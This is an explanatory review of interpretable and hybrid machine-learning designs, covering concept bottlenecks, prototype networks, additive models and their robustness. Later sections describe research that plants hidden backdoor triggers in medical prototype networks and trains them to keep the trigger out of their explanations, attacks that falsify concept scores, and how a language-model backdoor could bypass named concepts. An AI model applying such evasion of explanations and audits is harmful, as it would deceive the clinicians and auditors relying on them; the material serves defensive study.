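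Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs can give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can closely match the scores of a model that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race itself. The scores could still be unfair to Black defendants, but for a different reason that would need a different remedy.

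An algorithm called CORELS produced a much simpler model from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

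According to Rudin, this list makes both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Typing mistakes are also more likely on a long form. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake.

To find the list, CORELS minimises the sum

share of training cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

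With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the share of wrong predictions by at least one percentage point. The resulting rules make some possible biases obvious. The first, for example, treats young men more harshly than young women, and a court can debate this before using the model. However, COMPAS is not a deep network. Experts designed it, and Rudin says it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison is therefore good evidence against secrecy and needless complexity, but not against neural networks.

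Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, partly because a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. She adds that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss one benefit of a readable model, which is that it helps people find and correct mistakes in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%, and her team gained more by correcting data errors they noticed while reading the models.

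She proposes a rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task.

### Whether accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London objected in 2019 that demonstrated accuracy can matter more than explanation, at least in medicine, and called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument before answering it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. In London's view, patients mainly need to know that a treatment works. If a black box finds 95 of every 100 cancers and an interpretable model finds 90, a hospital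 that insists on the interpretable model misses five more patients.

A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

London and Rudin disagree less than it seems. Rudin's rule would forbid a black box only where a readable model is just as accurate, and London objects to giving up accuracy, so a regulator could satisfy both. They mostly disagree about how often readable models are less accurate, which is an empirical question. London's position also depends on how people demonstrate accuracy. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals showed that a held-out test is not enough, and even a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut.

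In their reply, Hatherley and colleagues point out that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing that it does well, and they do so more often when it seems opaque. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases. A black box is right in 90%, but they follow it only half the time. A readable model is right in 88%, and they follow it nine times out of ten. If they are equally likely to follow good and bad advice, their final accuracy is

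with the black box: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85%

with the readable model: 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 80% = 87.2%

The less accurate model would then lead to better decisions. But this depends on doctors following transparent models more, and in the apartment-price experiments laypeople gave the transparent model no more weight than the black box. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that such cases may occur, and confirming that they do would take a trial comparing patients' health under the two kinds of model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against medical black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations, which seems a fair reading of the debate.

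### Concept bottleneck models

Hybrid designs for images use a neural network to process the image. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one version as f(g(x)). The network g turns an image x into scores for named concepts, and a second part, f, makes a decision using only those scores. For grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the researchers used ten signs that radiologists already look for, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. Developers can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, then training it on images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the right answer.

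Suppose a model estimates the chance that a skin lesion is melanoma from three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1. The second part multiplies each score by a weight:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Uneven colour | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Asymmetry | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

It adds up the contributions and a fixed bias of −2.5, then converts the total s into a probability:

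s = 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.2 − 2.5 = 0.7

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) ≈ 0.67

A dermatologist examines the lesion, sees that its border is smooth, and concludes that a hair across the edge probably caused the network's error. She changes the first score to 0.1, which lowers its contribution to 0.2, the total to −0.9, and the probability to about 29%. With an ordinary network, she could only have accepted or rejected the 67% figure.

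Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values, and this generally improved the final answers. How well it works depends on the training. Developers can train f on the true concepts, train it on the concepts that g predicts, or train both parts together by minimising

decision error + λ × concept error

A network trained jointly with a small λ can improve its decisions by distorting the concepts. When the researchers set λ to 0.01 for the knee X-rays, giving the model the true concepts made its answers slightly worse.

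In the skin model, such distortion could hide a shortcut within a concept's score. If a specialist clinic sees more melanomas, the network might learn to score "irregular border" a little higher on photographs from that clinic. The label would still look sensible to the dermatologist, even though the score depended partly on where the photograph came from.

The network that recognises the concepts is as opaque as any other. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used post-hoc explanations to check which parts of the input the learned concepts depended on, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. Post-hoc explanations can mislead, so this finding is a reason for suspicion rather than proof. As Koh and colleagues acknowledge, accurate concept scores on held-out images do not fully establish that the network has learned the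 intended concepts either, because a model can get these scores right through shortcuts.

The design should make manipulation easier to notice, because an attacker has to change the concept scores to change the decision. A high score for an irregular border on a plainly round mole should make a doctor suspicious. But the attacker can change several scores slightly instead of changing one a lot. In the skin example, raising all three scores by 0.1 adds 0.45 to the total. That would move a lesion's total from −0.3 to 0.15, and its probability from 43% to 54%, though no single score would look strange.

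Named concepts make checks for bias more specific. An auditor can confirm that no concept refers to race or to a particular hospital, then compare each concept's accuracy across skin tones. If the network often misjudges lesion borders on dark skin, the developer knows to collect more examples of them. With an ordinary network, the auditor would see only that diagnoses were worse for that group.

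A doctor's correction may fail if the model also has a second path for information that the named concepts don't cover. She might set "irregular border" to 0.1 while the second path still carries the network's mistaken estimate of the border. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that train the model to keep information about the named concepts out of that path.

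Labelling thousands of images with concepts is expensive. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to avoid this in *ANYBOTTLE*. They start with an ordinary black-box classifier, which acts as a teacher, and a large pool of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, the method finds the images on which a new model, built from the features chosen so far, reproduces the teacher's outputs worst. It then looks for regions of those images that the teacher uses and the new model does not, and adds the feature that best accounts for the difference. Once the few dozen features have been chosen, an AI can name them by editing images and observing which changes each feature responds to.

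The finished model uses its concepts one at a time and can stop once its confidence is high enough, so it may need only a few for a clear image. A person can check a few dozen concept names, but hardly thousands. Stammer and colleagues recommend this check because a well-named concept may still rely on a shortcut. The risk is probably greater than with human labels, since a model that learns to copy a black box may also copy its shortcuts.

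### Prototype networks

A prototype network decides by comparison with stored examples, so nobody has to list concepts in advance. Rudin describes one that identifies birds. During training, it picks out parts of training photographs that are typical of each species, such as the head or the throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the bird resemble each stored part, then adds up the weighted similarities for each species:

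score for a species = w₁ × similarity to part 1 + w₂ × similarity to part 2 + …

If all the weights are 1, a bird whose head and throat match those of the clay-coloured sparrow at 0.9 and 0.7 scores 1.6 for that species. If they match those of another sparrow at 0.6 and 0.8, that species scores 1.4, so the network picks the clay-coloured sparrow. The network can display the matching pairs of pictures, and Rudin stresses that these comparisons are the actual calculation, not an explanation produced afterwards.

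The measure of similarity remains opaque because the network learns it. A person may assume that two throats match because of their colour, when the network matched them on a faint texture that nobody can see. An attacker could use such a texture to make the network rate part of one bird as similar to part of another. The display might then show two pictures that look nothing alike, and a careful user could notice the mismatch.

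Developers can look through all of a model's prototypes before release. If one of the prototypes in an X-ray model were a hospital's metal token, the developer would see a picture of it even if they had not suspected a shortcut. Skin-cancer prototypes taken only from pale skin would similarly be a sign of bias. But somebody still has to recognise what is wrong with the picture, and a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as its sharpness, would not appear as a separate prototype.

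### Additive models and the pneumonia patients

An additive model, like the one that predicted bicycle rentals, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), used models of this form:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Log-odds are the same scale as the total s in the skin example. A doctor can see from the curve for age how much risk the model adds at 50 or at 85. The model may also include a limited number of terms for pairs of features, each shown as a coloured grid. Caruana and colleagues built the curves from small decision trees, so their model contains no neural network and is not a hybrid design. But additive models can serve as the readable part of a hybrid, and this case is the best-known example of a fault that people caught in time because the model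 was readable.

In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted sum like the second part of the skin model. Another team member's method learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

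The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma that treatment.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, which might have led a network to rate them as low-risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients, despite its lower accuracy.

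Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their additive model reached an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a popular kind of black box. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, and the additive model beat it by 0.015, although the new comparison did not include a neural network.

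The additive model learned the asthma pattern too, and the researchers could change it directly. Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and the asthma term is −0.3. For an asthma patient who is otherwise average, the total is −2.5 and the risk is 7.6%. Deleting the term returns the risk to 10%. If doctors think asthma should raise the risk, they can set the term to +0.3, which gives 13%.

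The researchers found problems in the other curves that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently treated such rates as normal and entered them as zero.

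This is some of the strongest evidence that a readable model can help people foresee failures. Nobody had planted the faults, and the researchers found them before using the model on patients. But the researchers were experts, and they were studying a table of only 46 features. An auditor can also test a black box on a table like that by varying one feature at a time and watching the output. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the reversed risk factors in the stroke models this way. The readable model's advantage is that it shows every curve without this testing.

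Neither method can show whether a pattern is a fault. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original pneumonia model correct for an insurer who wants to know which patients will die under normal care, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The curve is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma can tell whether it is a fault for a given use.

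Interpretable models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. The model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study closely, so the researchers sorted them by importance for each patient. In a model this large, a dangerous term that affected only a few patients could escape notice.

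### Neural perception with explicit rules

Some hybrid designs combine a network that recognises attributes with a component that reasons about them. The reasoning can be as simple as a rule that a road sign with a red circle and a slash means "no entry". People can easily check such a rule against the highway code and correct it without retraining the network. But the network's identification of the sign as red may be uncertain, so the system needs a way to reason with probabilities.

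A probabilistic circuit does this with a readable network of sums and products, which stores how often attributes and categories occur together. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study a design that considers every possible combination of attributes:

P(sign | image) = sum over all combinations of P(combination | image) × P(sign | combination)

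The recognition network supplies the first factor and the circuit supplies the second. The circuit is readable and shows which attributes led to the answer, but the recognition network remains a black box. Chen and Zhao prove that the limit on how far an attack can move the final answer depends only on the recognition network. Adding the circuit makes the system neither more nor less vulnerable.

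They also propose a version that tolerates some mistakes. Suppose the network gives probabilities of 0.95 for red, 0.98 for a circle and 0.95 for a slash. If the three are independent, the combination has a probability of 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.88. An attacker then changes the image so that the probability of red drops to 0.1. The new version counts combinations that are close to the expected one, as well as the exact match:

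| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All three attributes match "no entry" | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| At least two of the three match | 0.996 | 0.94 |

The second row barely changes, so the system still recognises the sign. This is safe only if every pair of signs differs in at least three attributes. Otherwise, a combination with one mistake could be equally close to another sign. An attacker who changes two attributes can still succeed. Chen and Zhao also find a trade-off between this protection and accuracy on unaltered images.

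Explicit reasoning could also let the system flag a result as suspicious instead of guessing if it matches no real sign, such as a blue circle with a slash. A skilled attacker would avoid detection by imitating a complete valid sign. Bias is easy to find in the rules if they mention a sensitive attribute, but the recognition network can still make more mistakes for some groups than for others.

### Sending hard cases to a black box

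Another kind of hybrid design uses a readable model for easy cases and a black box for the rest. A developer sets a confidence threshold. The readable model handles cases above the threshold, and people can inspect how it reached each result. The system sends the remaining cases to the black box, which is more accurate.

In an invented example, a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. A readable model decides the 800 easy ones and gets 2% wrong, or 16. A black box decides the 200 hard ones and gets 15% wrong, or 30, while the readable model would get 30% wrong, or 60. The combination makes 46 mistakes, compared with 76 for the readable model alone, and the bank can explain 80% of its decisions.

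However, 30 of the 46 remaining mistakes come from the black box, so people can follow the decisions that were least likely to be wrong but can't see how the black box made most of the errors. An applicant might also alter a form just enough to get it sent to whichever model is easier to fool. Anthropic's cyberattack filter created a similar weakness by passing requests to an older model.

The design does give auditors one useful number, the share of each group's cases that go to the black box. If the readable model is less confident about immigrants because the training data include few of them, more of their applications will go to the black box, and fewer immigrants will get a reason when the bank refuses them. A bank can measure this share from its logs without examining either model. It could also avoid the problem by keeping hard cases in the readable part and using more concepts for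 them, as Stammer and colleagues do.

### Language models with built-in concepts

Language models are a harder case because no short list of concepts can cover everything people write about. The position paper *From Found to Designed* (2026) observes that researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core structure of these models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes one of the larger attempts, Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs.

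The team first needed a library of concepts. It used software to extract hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with them. Steerling-8B has an ordinary language model's layers at the bottom and a concept layer just before the output. The score it gives to each possible next piece of text is an exact sum:

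score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

If the named concept "contract law" adds 1.2 to the score of the word "liable", a user can see that, turn the concept down and watch the score fall. The user can also trace an output to words in the prompt and to similar training data. A developer who finds an odd answer could therefore look for the training documents behind it, which most tools for examining finished models don't allow.

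Steerling-8B learned by filling in masked words, so masked words appear in its inputs both in ordinary use and in tests. This should make it harder for a dishonest developer to use the trick that fooled LIME and SHAP.

The best evidence of how interpretability affects performance comes from smaller models that the team trained with and without the concept layer, across a roughly thousandfold range of computing. The layer made the models somewhat worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. The layer accounts for 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, and the team calculates that this share would fall below 1% in the largest models. On average, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the benchmark scores of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. That comparison is weaker evidence of interpretability's effect, because the models also differed in data and design.

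Larger versions also predicted the named concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. These results are encouraging, but the team chose its own measures, and none of them tests whether a person can anticipate the model's mistakes.

Most of the computation remains opaque, because the concept layer comes after it. A user may learn that the concept "contract law" was active without learning why the lower layers activated it. A backdoor would probably not match any of the 33,000 named concepts, and its effect could pass through the unnamed ones. An auditor might notice that an output relied unusually heavily on unnamed concepts and so have reason to investigate. Bias may be easier to see if a named concept such as gender contributes to a hiring decision, but the model could also spread the bias over many concepts that look harmless.

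Other designs also try to make the inside of a language model easier to follow. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes Codebook Features, a 2024 method that restricts a model's internal states to a fixed vocabulary of codes. The model learns the codes without labels, and people can often recognise what the codes stand for.

Developers can also force most of a network's weights to be zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. If every unit receives input from 1,000 units in the layer below, a billion paths (1,000³) lead to each unit from three layers down. With ten inputs per unit, there are only 1,000. A person with some help from software could trace that many to find the small circuit responsible for one behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark. The restriction is likely to reduce performance, because a network with fewer nonzero weights can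 store less. Even a small circuit can contain units whose meaning nobody can work out, and an auditor using this method to find a backdoor must first decide which behaviour to trace.

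## Tests of hybrid designs against ordinary networks

To measure how much a readable part lowers a system's score, researchers have to keep the rest of the system the same. If a hybrid design and a black box started from different networks or were trained on different data, either difference could explain a gap in their scores.

### Accuracy on clean and damaged photographs

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tested three concept bottleneck models built on the same trained image encoder, CLIP. CLIP turns each photograph into 512 numbers, called its embedding. A concept layer turns the embedding into concept scores, and a final step chooses a category from weighted sums of those scores. Two of the models, Label-free and Post-hoc, define their concepts with ordinary words. The third, DCBM, uses groups of similar crops from the training photographs.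 For comparison, the researchers also tested a plain linear classifier that chose a category directly from the embedding.

The researchers used photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and from a set covering 200 bird species. They damaged the test images in ten ways, including blur, fog, electronic noise, dead pixels and patches that hid part of the view. The models had learned only from clean images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the middle of five levels of damage, averaged over the ten types.

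| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, damaged | Birds, clean | Birds, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8 | 45.1 | 75.8 | 35.1 |
| Label-free | 75.5 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 39.7 |
| Post-hoc | 72.0 | 49.7 | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| Plain linear classifier | 79.7 | 56.7 | 81.4 | 59.1 |

The plain classifier was more accurate than the concept models in every comparison. On clean images, the concept layer lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points on ImageNet and by 4 to 6 on birds. On damaged ImageNet photographs, two of the three concept models did worse than CLIP with no further training, which matches each image to the category names and scored 50.7%.

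The concept layer also made the models more fragile on birds, but not noticeably on ImageNet. With damaged images, the concept models lost 22 to 25 points on ImageNet and the plain classifier lost 23, though the concept models were less accurate to begin with. On birds, the plain classifier lost 22 points, while the concept models lost 27, 35 and 41. Bird species often differ only in small details, which noise and blur may destroy first, but the paper does not test this explanation.

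At the harshest level of damage, average accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70–75% to 27–35%. Accuracy was lowest with electronic noise (5–9%) and highest when patches of the image were hidden (47–54%). The researchers chose this level to be severe, so the results are more relevant to a badly faulty camera than to an ordinary rainy day.

### Wrong answers with plausible explanations

At that level, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet photographs and 89% to 100% of bird photographs. On average, fewer than two of the five highest-scoring concepts stayed in the top five. The embeddings changed much less. Their average cosine similarity to the clean versions was about 0.72, where 1 means two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

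One photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo shows how a small change can grow. DCBM has 2,048 concept scores for ImageNet, which are nearly equal and add up to 1. Before the final step, the model rescales each of them:

rescaled score = (score − average score) / usual spread

Dead pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The usual spread of this concept's scores was only about 0.00003, so its rescaled score dropped from 4.4 to 1.6. The model then classified the cockatoo as an American egret, another white bird. The other two models lack the step that makes DCBM's scores nearly equal, but their concepts changed order almost as much.

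The user still receives a category and a list of the concepts the model used to compute it, so the two will usually fit together. A list for the false egret might include "white feathers" and "long neck", which would reassure anyone who did not look closely at the bird. The list accurately describes the final step, but the mistake happened earlier, in the part of the model that nobody can read.

An automatic alarm that watches for unusually large or small scores would also miss the problem in DCBM, because the scores always add up to 1 and even the harshest damage changed their overall size by less than 0.1%. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues suggest monitoring the order of the concepts instead. However, they could see the order change because they had a clean copy of every image, which would not be available in a hospital or a car.

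These figures may overstate how misleading the explanations are. In a list of thousands of concepts, the new top concept could mean nearly the same as the old one, and the researchers measured how stable the scores were, not whether people were misled. The reordering also may not have caused most of the errors. On ImageNet, the plain classifier, which has no concepts to reorder, lost about as much accuracy at the middle level, so much of the loss there probably came from the embedding.

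### Removing the unstable concepts

Some concepts moved much more than others. The researchers gave each one a shift score, which is the average size of the change in its score when an image is damaged:

shift = average of |score on damaged image − score on clean image|

The researchers removed the concepts with the largest shifts and retrained the final step on clean images. At the middle level of damage, this raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on birds. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most half a point, except in one case where it fell by 1.6. Removing the same number of concepts at random always made the models worse, so the gains depended on which concepts were removed. The results were similar when the researchers left one type of damage out of the shift scores, which suggests that a developer doesn't need to know in advance what will go wrong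 with the camera.

DCBM made the largest gain. Its accuracy rose from 35.1% to 44.6% when it kept only 256 of its 1,024 bird concepts, but this was still far below the plain classifier's 59.1%.

The readable layer helped the researchers see what they were removing. DCBM's unstable concepts for ImageNet were mostly small, thin, blurry crops, and its stable ones were large, sharp crops of whole objects. A developer could use this pattern when building the next list of concepts. But a crop of a whole bird is a less informative explanation than a crop of its beak, so a list chosen for stability might be less useful to read.

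### Concepts that change while the answer stays the same

Damage of this kind is accidental. Two studies of deliberate attacks on concept bottleneck models reached opposite conclusions about whether the design helps.

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, studied attacks that change the concepts a model detects but not its final answer. In their example, an altered knee X-ray gets the same arthritis grade as before, but the score for bone spurs becomes very high. A doctor who trusted that score might prescribe expensive drugs or even surgery for a problem the patient does not have.

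They tested models for handwritten digits, birds and knee X-rays on images the models had classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of targeted concepts that the attack removed (or, for X-rays, changed by a large amount) without changing the final answer.

| How the model was trained | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and answers together | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Concepts first, then answers | 44 | 56 | 54 |
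| Together, with a defence | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Concepts first, then together, with a defence | 18 | 23 | 1 |

The defence was to include altered images in the training. It worked very well on the X-rays but less well on birds, where the attack still removed at least about a quarter of the targeted concepts. Training the concepts first made them harder to manipulate than joint training did, probably because joint training lets the concept scores pick up accidental links with the final answer. But training the concepts first also made the final answers less accurate.

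*Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model's final answer was still correct after an attack. On bird images, an ordinary network was more accurate when the images were clean and under the weakest attacks. Under a stronger attack, a model that had learned its concepts first scored 10.7 points higher than the ordinary network and 9 points higher than a jointly trained concept model. On digit images, the concepts-first model led the ordinary network by less than 4 points.

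The paper concludes that concept bottlenecks are inherently more robust, but its other results weaken this claim. When the researchers added altered images to every model's training, the ordinary network did about 9% better than the concept models on birds. It also did better against attack strengths not used in training and against two other kinds of attack. This training is a standard defence, so a developer concerned about attacks would probably use it, and would then get better results from the ordinary network on this task.

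The mathematical argument in the paper is not convincing either. It measures vulnerability as the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. For a model f(x) = h(g(x)), where g finds the concepts and h makes the decision, the chain rule gives, in the simplest case of one input and one concept,

rate of change of f = rate of change of g × rate of change of h

Rasheed and colleagues reason that the product should be small because g discards irrelevant detail. But they describe the ordinary network in the same form, with unnamed features in the middle, and the chain rule applies in the same way whether or not the features are named. If the rates are 0.5 and 10 in the concept model and 2 and 2 in the ordinary network, the products are 5 and 4, so the concept model is more vulnerable.

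### Why the two studies disagree

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, trace the conflict to different measures of robustness and different kinds of change to the image. The skin-lesion model used earlier to explain concept bottlenecks shows how both findings can be true of one model. Suppose an attack lowers its score for an irregular border and raises its score for asymmetry:

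before the attack: 2 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 − 2.5 = 0.7

after the attack: 2 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 1.0 − 2.5 = 0.7

The chance of melanoma is 67% before and after the attack, so the attack failed by Rasheed and colleagues' measure. It succeeded by Sinha and colleagues' measure, because the doctor now sees a strongly asymmetrical lesion with a fairly regular border.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the designs under controlled conditions using a program that generates images. They could make small changes to the program's internal code, which alter an image gradually, or switch named attributes on and off. An ordinary network and a concept model built on the same kind of network then classified the images. On generated birds, the concept model changed its answer more often than the ordinary network at every strength tested, but only one of these differences remained significant after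 correction for the number of tests. On a simpler task with ten categories, both models were almost perfectly stable.

Results were more mixed for deliberate attacks. The concept model resisted attacks on the internal code better than the ordinary network, but it was more vulnerable to attacks on the named attributes. More concepts did not reliably help. When the researchers switched many attributes at once on the ten-category task, the concept model with 27 concepts was slightly more stable than the ordinary network, while the version with 36 was slightly less stable.

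The explanation that the earlier studies measured different things seems right, because their measures differ. The new experiments support it only indirectly, because they used generated images on which both models had already agreed and did not repeat the earlier attacks, which altered individual pixels of ordinary images.

The concept-level attack may be the more serious one for a hospital, which bought the concept model so that doctors could read the concepts. An ordinary network has no concept scores for an attacker to falsify.

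### Birds explained by car parts

Prototype networks have a different weakness. Their explanations are pictures, and people shown two pictures side by side tend to look for a resemblance and find one. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested how much the pictures matter to the network's accuracy. They took ProtoViT, a recent prototype network for recognising bird species, replaced its stored bird parts with car parts, and trained it a little further.

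| Version of the network | Bird parts | Parts of birds from other species | Car parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| Largest | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| Middle | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With car parts, the most accurate version still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, almost matching the 85.8% that ProtoViT's inventors had published, but its explanations were absurd. In another version, the main reason for identifying a least auklet was that its eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Many other matches seemed to depend on colour, with blue birds matched to blue cars and red birds to red ones.

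Like any prototype network, this one calculated its answer from comparisons with stored examples, and it did compare the auklet's eye with a stored headlight. But its learned measure of similarity need not match anything people see. An accurate network can therefore give an explanation that faithfully records its calculation but gives the user no good reason to believe the answer.

Somebody had to tamper with the network to get this result, and anyone who looked through its prototypes would notice the cars. Parts of birds from the wrong species are a more realistic worry, because they reduce accuracy only slightly in the larger versions and few reviewers would spot them. The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that a network's prototypes are meaningful, though it does not prove that they are meaningless in a network trained without tampering.

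### Hidden triggers in medical prototype networks

Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, which they had trained to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. The trigger, a small patch in a corner of the image, changed the diagnosis in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the task and the underlying network. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 6 points, and it did not fall at all for the skin-lesion network on which the trigger worked 97% of the time.

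An explanation would expose a crude backdoor by highlighting the patch, so the researchers trained the networks to keep the patch out of their explanations. In one version, the explanation for an image with the trigger looked much like the explanation for the same image without it. In another, the network highlighted new and convincing evidence for the wrong diagnosis. This sometimes failed, usually for one particular patch or corner, and the explanation then included the patch as a reason.

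Reviewing all the prototypes before release can expose a shortcut such as a hospital's metal token, but it would not have exposed these backdoors, because the stored pictures come from ordinary images that don't contain the trigger. A buyer who trusted the design might even check it less carefully than the buyer of a black box would.

PIP-Net's inventors reported that it could detect unfamiliar kinds of images and leave them unclassified, but Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this. Their networks, trained on skin and bone images, treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar medical images.

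They suggest using concept bottleneck models where security matters. Nobody can swap a labelled concept for a car part in the same way, and a person can check a claim such as "irregular border" against the image. A shortcut that worked through the concepts would at least be labelled. But they did not test this advice and knew of no research on backdoors in concept bottleneck models. They also warn that an attacker could target the software that many newer models use to generate and label concepts automatically.

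The advice has some merit, because a false claim in words is easier to check than a vague resemblance between two image patches. But Sinha and colleagues had already shown that attackers can falsify the named concepts, so the advice works only if somebody compares the concepts with the image. Nobody will do that for thousands of concepts or thousands of patients a day.

### Rules that tolerate a wrong attribute

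Chen and Zhao tested the version of their neural probabilistic circuits that tolerates some wrong attributes by also counting near matches. If any two categories differ in at least d attributes, the number of wrong attributes it can allow for is

r = (d − 1) / 2, rounded down

One task was to add up five handwritten digits in an image. The researchers allowed only combinations of digits that differed from one another in all five places, so d = 5 and r = 2. Under a strong attack on one digit, the plain version's accuracy fell below 40%, while the robust version's stayed above 80%. When the attack targeted two digits, the robust version was up to 37 points more accurate than the best of the other concept-based designs. Its advantage tended to shrink once the attacker targeted more than r digits.

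Allowing for more mistakes does not always help. With r = 5, every possible combination counts as close to every category, so the model's answer does not depend on the image. Its accuracy was 29.9% both with and without the attack, which makes it perfectly robust in a narrow sense but useless.

Traffic signs were a harder test, with r equal to 1, and the advantage over the other designs disappeared as the attacks grew stronger. The recognition network had apparently learned shortcuts between attributes. In the training data, for example, diamond-shaped signs were always white, so the network may have used the shape to decide the colour. An attack on one attribute then caused errors in others, and the system had more errors than it could tolerate. Training on altered images reduced this effect and restored much of the advantage.

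All the designs classified more than 98% of clean images correctly, so greater robustness came with almost no loss of accuracy on these tasks. But the researchers had selected images to keep the categories distinct, and real road signs and diseases may be harder to tell apart. They also compared only concept-based designs, so the results show that one kind of readable part can be safer than another, but not whether any of these designs is safer than an ordinary network.

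### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Even without an attacker, a hybrid design with explicit rules can learn the wrong concepts and still give the right answers. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* is one of several papers on it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a driving system whose rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network mistakes every pedestrian for a red light and every red light for a pedestrian, the car will still stop every time it should.

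The rule is correct and readable, and a test of the car's decisions would find no errors. But the same concepts can cause errors when they are used for another purpose. If an engineer reused the network in an ambulance and added a rule that it may pass a red light in an emergency but must always stop for pedestrians, the ambulance would stop at red lights and drive on when somebody was crossing.

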